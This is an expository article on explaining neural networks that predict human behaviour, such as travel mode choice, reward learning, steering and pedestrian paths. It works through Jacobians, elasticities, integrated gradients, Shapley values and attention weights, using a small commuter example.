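# Jacobians and attention maps as explanations of neural networks that model human behaviour

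## Networks that predict what people do, and what it means to explain one

Researchers train a behavioural model on records of what people did so that it can predict what people will do in a given situation. Transport planners use these models to forecast how many commuters will switch to the train after a fare change. Psychologists use them to study how people learn from rewards, and engineers use them to make a car steer roughly as a human driver would, or to anticipate where a pedestrian will step next. For decades, most behavioural models were short formulas that researchers wrote in advance. Many are now neural networks with thousands of adjustable numbers, and reading those numbers reveals almost nothing about what the network has learned. Two common tools for finding out are the network's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when an input changes slightly, and its attention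 map, a display of the weights that some networks give to parts of their input. The results often look like findings about human behaviour, but whether they are depends on how the network works and on exactly what researchers claim the results show.

### Three cases

*Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis* (Wang, Wang and Zhao, 2018) uses a neural network to predict how people choose to travel. The data come from a survey in Singapore, in which 2,073 people made 8,418 choices about hypothetical trips. They could walk, take public transit, use ride hailing, ride in a self-driving car or drive themselves. The network takes in 25 numbers about the person and the options, such as income, driving cost and driving time, and outputs a probability for each of the five modes.

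In a reward task, the input is a history of choices and rewards. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) asked 101 people to press a left or a right button to earn snacks. About two thirds of them were patients with depression or bipolar disorder. In each 40-second block, one button earned a snack with a probability of 0.25, 0.125 or 0.08 and the other with a probability of 0.05, and participants had to learn which was better by trying them. The network for this task is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one trial to the next. It receives the last button press and the last reward, updates its state, and gives the probability that the person will press each button on the next trial.

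A network that steers a car predicts a number rather than a choice from a short list. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip maker NVIDIA collected about 72 hours of human driving and trained a network with about 250,000 adjustable numbers to turn a camera image directly into a steering command. They wrote no rules about lane markings or guard rails. The command is one divided by the turning radius, so it is zero on a straight road, negative to the left and positive to the right. Models of walking also predict a movement. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) explains that most of them encode the recent path of a person and the paths of the people nearby, then combine the two to forecast where the person will go. Social-LSTM, which Yue and Wang (2025) credit in *Recent Deep Learning in Crowd Behaviour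 Analysis* with starting the deep-learning work on this problem, predicts the next position as a bell-shaped probability distribution over points on the ground.

### From inputs to probabilities

A network is a chain of simple calculations, called layers, that takes a list of numbers as input. A layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. Repeating this with different weights and constants produces a new list, which the next layer processes in the same way. In symbols, a layer computes max(0, Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights and b the list of constants. Replacing negative totals with zero allows the network to represent nonlinear relationships. Without this step, the whole chain would reduce to a single weighted sum plus a constant.

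The last layer gives one score for each option. Choice modellers call this score the utility of the option, and people in machine learning call it a logit. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each utility and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

P(option k) = e^V(k) / (sum of e^V(j) over all options j)

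The probabilities are therefore positive and add up to one. They depend only on the differences between utilities, so adding 5 to every utility doesn't change the probabilities.

Consider a commuter with two options and a model small enough to work out by hand, with costs in dollars:

V(car) = 1 − 0.2 × cost − 0.05 × minutes

V(transit) = −0.2 × cost − 0.05 × minutes

The 1 in the first line represents a preference for the car unrelated to its cost or travel time. If the car trip costs $10 and takes 20 minutes, its utility is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. If transit costs $2 and takes 32 minutes, its utility is −0.4 − 1.6 = −2. The utilities are equal, so softmax gives each option a probability of 0.5. If parking goes up by a dollar, the car's utility falls to −2.2 and its probability to about 0.45.

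This small model is a multinomial logit, the standard tool of choice modelling, and it is also a network with no hidden layers. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden showed that softmax follows if people always take the option with the highest utility and each utility includes a random term drawn from a Gumbel distribution. Wang, Wang and Zhao rely on this result when they treat the last-layer scores of a deep network as utilities. A deep network and a logit model then differ only in how they compute the scores. However, McFadden's result is about mathematical form and does not show that people have such scores in their minds.

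The network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. For each recorded choice, the network computes the probability of what the person did, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If our commuter drove, a prediction of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a prediction of 0.45 gives 0.80. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the average penalty, known as cross-entropy. Steering has no list of options, so it needs no softmax. Bojarski and colleagues minimised the squared gap between the network's command and the driver's. Because a large network can memorise its training data, researchers judge it on people or trips that they kept out of training.

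This kind of training rewards a network only for behaving like people. Dezfouli and colleagues did not train their network to collect snacks, but when they let it play the task by itself, it still favoured the better button because the participants had.

### What a network gains over a formula, and what it loses

The usual argument for networks is that they predict better. In the Singapore data, the deep networks beat the logit model by about 5 to 8 percentage points. The typical gap may be smaller. *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2021) tested 105 models on three travel datasets and found the traditional ones only 3 to 4 points behind the best. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider margin for reward learning. In a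 task with four options, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, a recurrent network predicted 68.3% of the choices of people not in its training data, against 60.6% for the best hand-made model.

The other argument is that nobody has to know the right formula beforehand. In the snack task, healthy participants and those with depression were *less* likely to repeat a button press that had just paid off. Q-learning, the standard formula for such tasks, raises the value of an action after each reward, so it predicts the opposite, and no setting of its parameters can reverse this. Dezfouli and colleagues wrote a more general version that could fit the pattern, but they had to notice the pattern first. The recurrent network learned it from the data and still predicted better than the more general formula.

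More flexible models need more data. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) uses networks of one or two units, which have 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in a classical model. In the animal experiments, networks fitted to a single subject needed between 500 and 3,000 trials to outperform the classical models, although using information from other subjects reduced that number considerably.

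The larger loss with a network is that its individual weights are hard to interpret. In the commuter's model, each dollar lowers utility by 0.2 and each minute lowers it by 0.05. Dividing the second number by the first gives a value of 25 cents a minute, or $15 an hour. Planners call this the value of time and use it to decide whether a faster line is worth building. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) describes models of this sort as ones in which every element represents something in the world. It contrasts two models of school grades in Portugal. In a linear model, one more point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics. A three-layer network that also uses the other information about the students cuts the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but a large weight inside it may raise the predicted grade, lower it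 or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

Studying the weights more closely would not help much either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, a companion to the Singapore study, that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same choice probabilities. For example, swapping two units in a layer along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. They conclude that researchers should interpret the function as a whole, for instance by looking at how the probability of driving changes as its cost rises.

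That function may be odd. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*, tested Mitra, a large network trained on many tables of data before it was applied to travel. Mitra correctly predicted 77.7% of choices in a Swiss dataset, against 63.7% for a logit model, and 74.2% against 69.8% in a London dataset. But when they slightly raised the cost of one option in the London data, Mitra's predicted probability of that option fell in only 50.8% of cases. The logit model's fell every time, because its builders had forced the cost coefficient to be negative. So the more accurate model was a poor guide to what happens if fares go up, which is what a planner would want to know.

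Some researchers try to keep part of the formula. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) lists several such hybrids, including TasteNet-MNL, in which a network sets the coefficients for each traveller and an ordinary logit model uses them to compute choice probabilities. Many networks have no such readable part, so explaining them requires probing the trained model.

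### What an explanation can claim

Explanations of behavioural models make claims of three kinds, and people who use them often slide from one to another.

A *dependence claim* is about how the model's predictions vary with its inputs, for example, "Adding a dollar to the cost of the car trip lowers the predicted probability of driving from 0.50 to 0.45." Anyone who can run the model can check this by changing the input.

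A *mechanism claim* is about how the model computes its predictions internally. Suppose one program calculates the utility of each option and then compares the two. Another first finds the differences in cost (8 dollars) and time (−12 minutes), then computes 1 − 0.2 × 8 + 0.05 × 12 = 0, which again means even odds. The programs give the same output for every input, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. Telling them apart requires looking inside, preferably with an intervention, which means deliberately changing an internal part to see how the output changes.

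A *claim about people* explains why they act as they do, for example that commuters leave the car at home because parking has become more expensive. Such a claim needs evidence from the world, and even a perfect understanding of the model is not enough. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, even a well-designed analysis of a predictive model reveals associations in the data, not causes.

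The choice between these aims can change the scores an explanation gives. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. They then used two versions of the same method to score each variable's contribution. One version gave body mass index a score of zero because it was not an input to the model. The other gave it some credit because it is correlated with variables that were inputs. Chen and colleagues defend the first version for explaining the model and the second for learning about the world. This seems right, though a score based on correlation doesn't show that body mass index causes deaths.

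*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a driving example in which a claim about what a model depends on is true, but the corresponding claim about people is false. A network learns to brake from recordings of a human driver. The camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. The model's braking therefore depends on the light, which one could confirm by editing the light out of the image. But the light doesn't cause human drivers to brake. They brake because there is a pedestrian in the road, and braking turns on the light.

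De Haan and colleagues illustrated the effect with the dashboard and also produced it in experiments. When they added a record of the previous action to a network's input in the video game Pong, the network predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse than one without that record. Good prediction of recorded behaviour therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the causes of that behaviour. Wang, Sun and colleagues suspect a similar problem behind Mitra's failures. They suggest that if wealthier travellers take more expensive trips and also have firm habits, a model may learn to associate high cost with being chosen.

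### Faithfulness, plausibility, stability and non-identification

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation agrees with what the network computes. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing the two. A correct picture of the braking network would highlight the dashboard light and look like a mistake, while a picture that highlighted the pedestrian would be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve people judging an explanation's quality. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, and that researchers should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.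 Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. They rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results can vary between tasks and models.

*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when the network is retrained on the same data. Training starts from random weights, so a second run usually produces a somewhat different network. *Non-identification* means that several different models fit the data equally well, so the data give no basis for choosing among them.

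The commuter's model can show what this means in practice. Suppose that every car trip in the records happened to cost exactly 50 cents a minute. Then these three formulas give the same car utility for every recorded trip, including −2 for the trip of $10 and 20 minutes:

- 1 − 0.2 × cost − 0.05 × minutes
- 1 − 0.3 × cost
- 1 − 0.15 × minutes

No amount of such data can separate them. Suppose a city then adds a one-dollar toll and the trip takes as long as before. The probability of driving falls from 0.50 to 0.45 under the first formula, falls to 0.43 under the second, and stays at 0.50 under the third. Wang, Wang and Zhao use the term a little differently, for training runs that end in different networks with similar accuracy. These are separate problems, because a training procedure that always settled on the second formula would give a stable explanation even though the data could not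 rule out the other two.

Unstable explanations can still be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so the tests count differing explanations against the explanation method. The three formulas give the same predictions for every recorded trip but different predictions for the toll. "Cost does not matter" is a faithful explanation of only the third formula.

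## How a Jacobian is computed and read as behaviour

The one-dollar toll changed one input of the commuter's model and left the rest alone. A partial derivative describes the same comparison for a much smaller change. It is the change in an output divided by the change in one input, as that change shrinks towards zero and all other inputs stay the same. The Jacobian collects these derivatives in a table with a row for each output and a column for each input. For the commuter who can drive for $10 in 20 minutes or take transit for $2 in 32 minutes, the table is:

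| | Car cost ($) | Car minutes | Transit cost ($) | Transit minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(car) | −0.05 | −0.0125 | +0.05 | +0.0125 |
| P(transit) | +0.05 | +0.0125 | −0.05 | −0.0125 |

Each row is an input gradient. The top-left entry means that the probability of driving falls at a rate of 0.05 per dollar, which matches the drop from 0.50 to 0.45 when parking goes up by a dollar. The table applies only to this commuter and these two trips, and the same model would give a different table for someone who lives closer to a station. A steering network has a single output, so its Jacobian is a single row, with an entry for every colour value of every pixel.

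### Filling in the table

The simplest way to find a derivative is to change one input slightly and run the model again. If the car trip costs one cent more, its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4995, and dividing the change of −0.0005 by 0.01 gives a derivative of −0.05. This takes one extra run per input, which is quick for four inputs but slow for the 30,000 numbers in a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels.

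Backpropagation computes a whole row of the Jacobian at once, using the chain rule. If cost affects a hidden unit and that unit affects the utility, the effect of cost along that route is the product of the two effects. The total effect is the sum over all routes. Suppose two hidden units receive the car's cost with weights 1 and 2, and pass their values to the car's utility with weights −0.3 and 0.05. The routes contribute 1 × −0.3 = −0.3 and 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, so the derivative of the car's utility with respect to its cost is −0.2. In a deeper network, backpropagation starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time, using the derivatives from each layer to compute those for the layer before it.

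A unit whose total is negative is off. It outputs zero, and a tiny change in cost leaves it at zero, so the route through it adds nothing to the derivative. If the unit with weight 2 were off, the derivative would be −0.3 instead of −0.2. The slopes of such a network's utilities are therefore constant as long as the same units stay on, and can jump when a unit switches on or off.

One backward sweep produces one row of the Jacobian, so a network that predicts five travel modes needs five sweeps. Training uses the same procedure, but starts from the penalty and collects derivatives with respect to the weights. Hanada (2026) notes in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that, for a network with a million weights, nudging each weight separately would take about a million runs, while this procedure takes one forward and one backward sweep.

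Researchers used these derivatives before the current networks existed. Statisticians and engineers call the approach sensitivity analysis, and *NeuralSens* (2020), a software package for it, computes the derivatives by combining the Jacobians of successive layers. In 2010 Baehrens and colleagues used gradients to explain individual classifications. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied them to image classifiers in 2013, producing pictures that show how strongly each pixel affects the output, which became known as saliency maps. In choice modelling, Wang and colleagues cite a 2000 study of brand choice that plotted a network's outputs against its inputs.

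### From utilities to probabilities

Behavioural claims are usually about probabilities, while the layers of a choice network produce utilities. Softmax connects the two. Taking the natural logarithm of the softmax formula gives

ln P(i) = V(i) − ln(sum of e^V(k) over all options k)

Now differentiate both sides with respect to some input x. The left side becomes (dP(i)/dx) / P(i). On the right, the derivative of the last term is the sum of e^V(k) × dV(k)/dx divided by the sum of e^V(k), and each e^V(k) divided by that sum is just P(k). Multiplying through by P(i) gives

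dP(i)/dx = P(i) × (dV(i)/dx − sum of P(k) × dV(k)/dx over all options k)

An option therefore gains probability if its utility rises faster than the probability-weighted average utility of all the options. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, part of an online course in travel modelling, derives this expression for income, which can enter the utilities of several options at once.

The utility derivatives with respect to the car's cost are −0.2 for the car and 0 for transit, so their weighted average is −0.1. The car's probability changes by 0.5 × (−0.2 + 0.1) = −0.05 per dollar and transit's by 0.5 × (0 + 0.1) = +0.05. Each column of the table adds up to zero because the probabilities always add up to one.

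When an input enters only one option's utility, with coefficient b, the formula simplifies to b × P × (1 − P). Its size is largest at P = 0.5 and falls towards zero as P approaches 0 or 1. Two travellers with the same cost coefficient can therefore have different slopes. The slope is −0.05 per dollar if the predicted probability of driving is 0.5, and −0.018 if it is 0.9. A large slope may mean that a person cares a lot about money, or only that the predicted probabilities of the options are nearly equal.

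### Elasticity and the value of time

Economists often prefer percentages to slopes. The elasticity of a probability is its percentage change for a one percent change in an input:

elasticity = (dP/dx) × (x / P)

For the car's cost, the elasticity is −0.05 × 10 / 0.5 = −1. A 10% rise in the cost, from $10 to $11, lowers the probability of driving by about 10%, from 0.50 to 0.45. The elasticity for driving time is −0.0125 × 20 / 0.5 = −0.5. A cross-elasticity measures how the probability of choosing one option changes with the price of another. Here the elasticity of transit with respect to the car's cost is +1.

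The formula does not guarantee that an elasticity will have a sensible sign. *DeepLogit* (2025) reports elasticities for several models of public transport routes, calculated for 1,000 pairs of origins and destinations where travellers had not chosen the fastest route. One model had positive fare elasticities just above the minimum fare of 0.92 Singapore dollars, so it predicted that a slightly more expensive route would attract more people. This correctly describes how the model's predictions depend on fare, but it is hard to believe that passengers behave this way, and a planner would want to know what else differs between cheap and slightly more expensive routes.

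Dividing one derivative by another gives a marginal rate of substitution, the rate at which a change in one input makes up for a change in another. If the drive takes a minute longer, the probability of driving falls by 0.0125. A dollar off the cost raises it by 0.05, so a discount of 0.0125 / 0.05 = $0.25 restores it. When the inputs are time and money, this rate is the value of time. Here it is $0.25 a minute, or $15 an hour, as before. For comparison, California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), lists federal values of $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 for travel between cities. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) calculates the value of time for language models by fitting a logit-type formula to their rankings of hypothetical trips.

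In the commuter's model, the factor P × (1 − P) appears in both probability derivatives and cancels, so the utility derivatives give the same ratio, 0.05 / 0.2. In a network that mixes all its inputs, the cost of driving can also affect the score for transit, so the two ratios may differ. *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a study of travel choice, uses utility derivatives, while Wang and colleagues use probability derivatives. Probabilities seem safer, because adding the same quantity to every utility can change the utility derivatives without changing any prediction.

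### Where a local slope misleads

A derivative describes how a model behaves near one point. If an employer paid the full $10 for the car trip, extrapolating the slope of −0.05 per dollar would put the probability of driving at 1.0. The model itself gives 0.88, because the free trip has a utility of 0 and transit has a utility of −2. If the employer added a $5 bonus for driving, the slope would give an impossible probability of 1.25.

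The opposite error is easier to miss. If the trip costs $40, the car's utility is −8 and almost nobody drives:

| Car cost | P(car) | Slope of P(car) per dollar | Elasticity | Slope of V(car) per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.88 | −0.021 | 0 | −0.2 |
| $10 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −1 | −0.2 |
| $40 | 0.0025 | −0.0005 | −8 | −0.2 |

Cost is why the model predicts such a low probability of driving for this commuter at $40; at $10 the odds would be even. But the slope at $40 is about a hundredth of its value at $10, so ranking inputs by slope would make cost seem hardly to matter. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines saturation as this flattening of the output around the input. The slope still correctly shows what one more dollar would do, but it is a poor explanation of why the predicted probability is so low.

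The last two columns suggest a partial remedy. The elasticity at $40 is large because the tiny slope is divided by a tiny probability and multiplied by a high price. The utility has the same slope at every price. Reading utilities avoids the flattening from softmax, but hidden layers can cause flattening too. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

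### From slopes to contributions

Attribution methods address the question that the slope leaves open, by giving each input a share of the prediction. The simplest multiplies each derivative by the value of its input:

gradient times input = x(j) × dF/dx(j)

Here F is the output to explain and x(j) is one of the inputs. For the car's utility, cost contributes 10 × −0.2 = −2 and time contributes 20 × −0.05 = −1, and adding the constant 1 gives exactly the utility of −2. An analyst would do the same calculation by hand for any formula that only adds up weighted inputs. For the probability, cost contributes −0.5, which is the elasticity multiplied by P, so choice modellers and machine learning researchers have been computing nearly the same number under different names.

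Gradient times input also uses the slope at one point, so saturation affects it too. It also depends on which value of an input counts as zero. If an analyst records the car's cost as the difference from a city average of $10, our commuter's $10 cost becomes zero and so does its contribution, even though an adjusted constant in the model keeps every prediction the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* with two networks that recognised handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, with constants in its first layer that cancelled the shift. The networks had identical outputs and gradients, but gradient times input produced different pictures for them.

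*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, makes the starting point explicit and uses slopes from more than one place. The analyst picks a baseline x′, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, and averages the derivative along the way:

IG(j) = (x(j) − x′(j)) × ∫ dF/dx(j) at x′ + a(x − x′), for a from 0 to 1

One possible baseline for the $40 trip makes the car trip free and keeps every other input the same. The slope is close to zero near $40 but much steeper at points between $0 and $40, and it averages about −0.022 per dollar. Multiplying by 40 gives cost a contribution of −0.88, the full drop from 0.88 to almost zero. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though a translation network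 needed up to 1,000.

The contributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), which is called completeness. If only one input differs from the baseline, running the model twice gives the same number with less effort. The method becomes useful when several inputs change together. Suppose the baseline is a free car trip that takes no time and has a probability of 0.95. Changing to the $10, 20-minute trip lowers the probability by 0.45, and integrated gradients assigns −0.30 to cost and −0.15 to time. Completeness alone does not justify this split, because −0.40 and −0.05 also add up to −0.45.

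Sundararajan and colleagues support the split with further requirements. An input that never affects the output should get zero attribution, two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions, and the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks should be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Together with completeness, these requirements leave only methods that add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Some researchers give up this symmetry to use other paths, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that these variants still satisfy completeness.

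The analyst still has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a score near zero that also conveys an absence of signal, such as a black image. Travel has no obvious equivalent. A free trip is very attractive, and a trip with almost no chance of being chosen would have to be extremely expensive or slow. The contribution of cost at $40 is −0.88 against a free trip, −0.50 against a $10 trip, and zero in a city where the average cost is $40 and serves as the baseline. Each number is correct for its own baseline, so an attribution is incomplete unless the baseline is stated.

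Even a baseline that sounds natural can depend on how the data are stored. In the digit experiment, Kindermans and colleagues got the same picture from both networks when the baseline was the darkest pixel value, but not when it was zero, which is black on one scale and white on the other. When they shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, none of the baselines they tried for integrated gradients gave matching pictures.

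Averaging over noisy copies, or SmoothGrad, deals with a different problem. The slopes of a network can jump whenever a hidden unit switches on or off, so neighbouring inputs may have quite different gradients. SmoothGrad makes N copies of the input, adds random noise to each and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(j) = (1/N) × sum of dF/dx(j) at (x + noise) over the N copies

This often produces cleaner pictures, but it helps with saturation only if the noise reaches beyond the flat region. For the $40 trip, noise with a standard deviation of $2 leaves the average slope at about −0.0005. Kindermans and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad has the same faults as whatever method it averages.

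### Shapley values

Shapley values need no gradients, so they also work for models that have none. They come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs. The analyst adds the inputs to the prediction one at a time, records how much each changes it, and averages over every possible order:

Shapley(j) = sum over S of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × ( v(S with j) − v(S) )

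In this formula, p is the number of inputs, S runs over all sets of inputs that leave out j, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

Starting from a baseline of a free and instant car trip, raising the cost to $10 first lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.73, a change of −0.22. If the time has already been raised to 20 minutes, raising the cost lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.50, a change of −0.38. The average change for cost is −0.30, and the same calculation for time gives −0.15. These values match integrated gradients to two decimals.

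Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also divide credit very differently. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two inputs, which have values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at zero until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, and it is hard to see what experiment on the network could settle it.

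Shapley values also take a lot of computation. With p inputs, each input has 2^(p−1) combinations of the others, or almost 17 million for a travel model with 25 inputs. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, describe approximations that sample the combinations, including the widely used KernelSHAP. They also list several ways to fill in the absent inputs: fixed baseline values, values drawn from the whole dataset, or values drawn from cases similar to the one being explained. Chen and colleagues' two scores for body mass index differ because of this choice. Drawing from the whole dataset may create impossible cases, such as a ten-mile walk that takes five minutes, and the explanation then includes the model's output for them.

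### One person or a whole population

Everything so far explains one prediction, but a planner usually wants a statement about a city. Averaging people's slopes can give a different answer from calculating the slope at their average inputs. Suppose two commuters differ only in the cost of driving, which is $10 for one and $40 for the other. Their slopes are −0.05 and −0.0005, which average to about −0.025, but a commuter with the average cost of $25 has a slope of only −0.009. The average of the slopes is the right figure for a small toll on both people, since neither of them pays $25. *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* averages this way for elasticities, calculating one for each person in the test data and then reporting the mean and the spread. For its graphs of how probabilities vary with driving time, however, it sets the other inputs to their averages.

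Averages of ratios can be misleading. If one traveller's cost derivative is close to zero, that person's value of time becomes very large and can dominate the mean. The median is more robust, and Wang and colleagues report a median of about $27 an hour for a single trained network.

An average can also hide opposite effects, because positive and negative values may cancel out. In a heart disease model that Wright and colleagues examine, higher blood pressure raises the predicted risk for some patients but lowers it for others over part of the range. Averaging absolute values, as is common for Shapley values, prevents cancellation but removes the sign, so a high score no longer shows whether an input encourages or discourages a choice.

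Another option is a *partial dependence plot*, which draws the average prediction as a curve. It sets one input to the same value for everyone, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. When inputs are correlated, the plot relies on predictions for unlikely people, such as 70-year-olds with the peak heart rates of much younger patients. *Accumulated local effects* reduce this problem by averaging small changes in the prediction only among people who already have roughly the input value being examined, then adding up those changes along the input's scale.

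### Units, scaling and yes-or-no inputs

A slope depends on the units of its input, so changing the units can reverse the ranking of two inputs even though the model behaves the same. With cost in dollars and driving time in minutes, the slopes are 0.05 for cost and 0.0125 for time, and cost appears to matter more. With time in hours, its slope is 0.75, and time appears to matter far more.

A common remedy is to multiply each slope by the standard deviation of its input, or to divide each input by its standard deviation before training. If car costs in the data have a standard deviation of $3 and driving times one of 15 minutes, the scores are 0.15 for cost and 0.19 for time. The ranking then depends on how much each input varied in the sample, so cost could rank first in a city with more uniform travel times, even if its residents had the same preferences. Elasticities also remove the units,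 and are −1 for cost and −0.5 for time, but they require inputs with a meaningful zero. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different, arbitrary zeros, so a one percent rise in temperature is a different change on each scale.

A yes-or-no input, such as whether a commuter has a parking permit, cannot change by a small amount in reality. Backpropagation still returns a derivative because the network can also take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.3. Suppose a permit adds 1 to the car's utility. For our commuter without a permit, the derivative is 0.25, but switching the input from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, an increase of 0.23. The derivative and the actual increase would differ more if the permit had a larger effect. TFResource therefore advises using differences instead of derivatives for such inputs.

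*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) recommends starting from each person's actual situation and changing only the category of interest. A common convention in econometrics first assigns everyone to a reference category, so it may compare two invented cases instead of a real case with an invented one. The software package *fmeffects* (2023) applies the idea to bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. It switches each dry day to a rainy one, records the change in predicted rentals, and averages over the dry days only. The same calculation works for prices without a derivative, as F(x + h) − F(x) for a chosen step h. For the employer who pays the full $10, it gives an increase of 0.38 in the probability of driving.

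## How attention maps are produced and read as behaviour

An analyst computes a Jacobian after the network has made its prediction, but attention weights take no extra work because the network produces them as part of the prediction. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether these weights explain even the network's own predictions. It is still tempting to read them as a record of what a person took into account, because they are never negative, add up to one, and correspond to recognisable things such as earlier trips or nearby people.

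### Scores, weights and a weighted average

Suppose a model predicts where a pedestrian will walk when two other people are around. One walks alongside the pedestrian, and the gap between them closes at 0.1 metres a second. The other is farther away but running towards the pedestrian, closing the gap at 5 metres a second.

An attention layer starts by giving each neighbour a score. It multiplies the inputs by learned weights to produce a list of numbers for the pedestrian, called the query, and one for each neighbour, called a key. The score is the dot product of query and key, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Long lists tend to produce large scores, which leave almost no gradient through softmax for the network to learn from. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that most current networks therefore divide the score by the square root of the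 list's length.

Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, just as it turns utilities into choice probabilities. Scores of 2.2 for the person alongside and 0 for the runner become weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Finally, the layer averages the neighbours' values using these weights. A value is usually another learned list of numbers, but here let it be the closing speed itself. In symbols, with q for the query, k for a key, d for the length of the lists and v for a value:

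s(j) = q · k(j) / √d

α(1), α(2), … = softmax of s(1), s(2), …

h = sum of α(m) × v(m) over all elements m

The output h is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59. An attention map would highlight the person alongside, whose weight is 0.9, but the runner contributes 0.5 of the 0.59, or about 85% of the output.

When values are lists of numbers, their direction matters as well as their size, because two values can partly cancel. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) defines an element's contribution as its attention weight, times the size of its value relative to the output, times the cosine of the angle between the value and the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured all three factors in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model whose elements are words or pieces of words. Weights alone explained 5.5% of the variation in contributions, or 45% when the first element of each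 text was excluded. With that element excluded, weight and direction together explained 83%. Deleting the elements with the largest contributions damaged the model's predictions more than deleting those with the largest weights.

### What the elements are in models of behaviour

In some models the elements are past moments. *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes* (2026) uses attention over a person's previous trips to predict the time, purpose and travel mode of the next one, with a mask that gives later trips a weight of zero. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) uses people's preferences between two recorded sequences of actions, and treats the attention weight on each moment as that moment's importance. However, the weights come from a network that predicts the next state of the sequence, and the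 moments that help it do this may not be the ones on which people based their preference.

The model in *Social Attention* (Vemula, Muelling and Oh, 2017) learns attention weights over everyone in a scene, whereas earlier models considered only neighbours within a fixed area and would miss a distant runner. Vemula and colleagues trained the model on recordings with 1,536 pedestrians, then analysed the weights to find out which people humans attend to in a crowd. That analysis draws a conclusion about people from the model's calculation. Such a conclusion is better supported in *Robot Navigation in Crowds by Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), which trained the weights on the gaze of a person steering a robot. The trained weights had a correlation of 0.74 with weights derived from gaze, compared with 0.63 for an earlier model's weights.

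Attention weights can also be assigned to the options a person chooses between. One version of the model in *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* computes weights over the travel modes available to each traveller, and the paper interprets them as each mode's relative contribution. For camera images, including those in driving models, the weights apply to small regions and form a heat map over the picture. *DeepLogit* nevertheless keeps the inputs that planners care about most out of the attention layers in one of its models. Land-use and other variables pass through those layers, while fare, travel time, walking time and transfers have fixed coefficients that an analyst can read directly, without interpreting attention weights.

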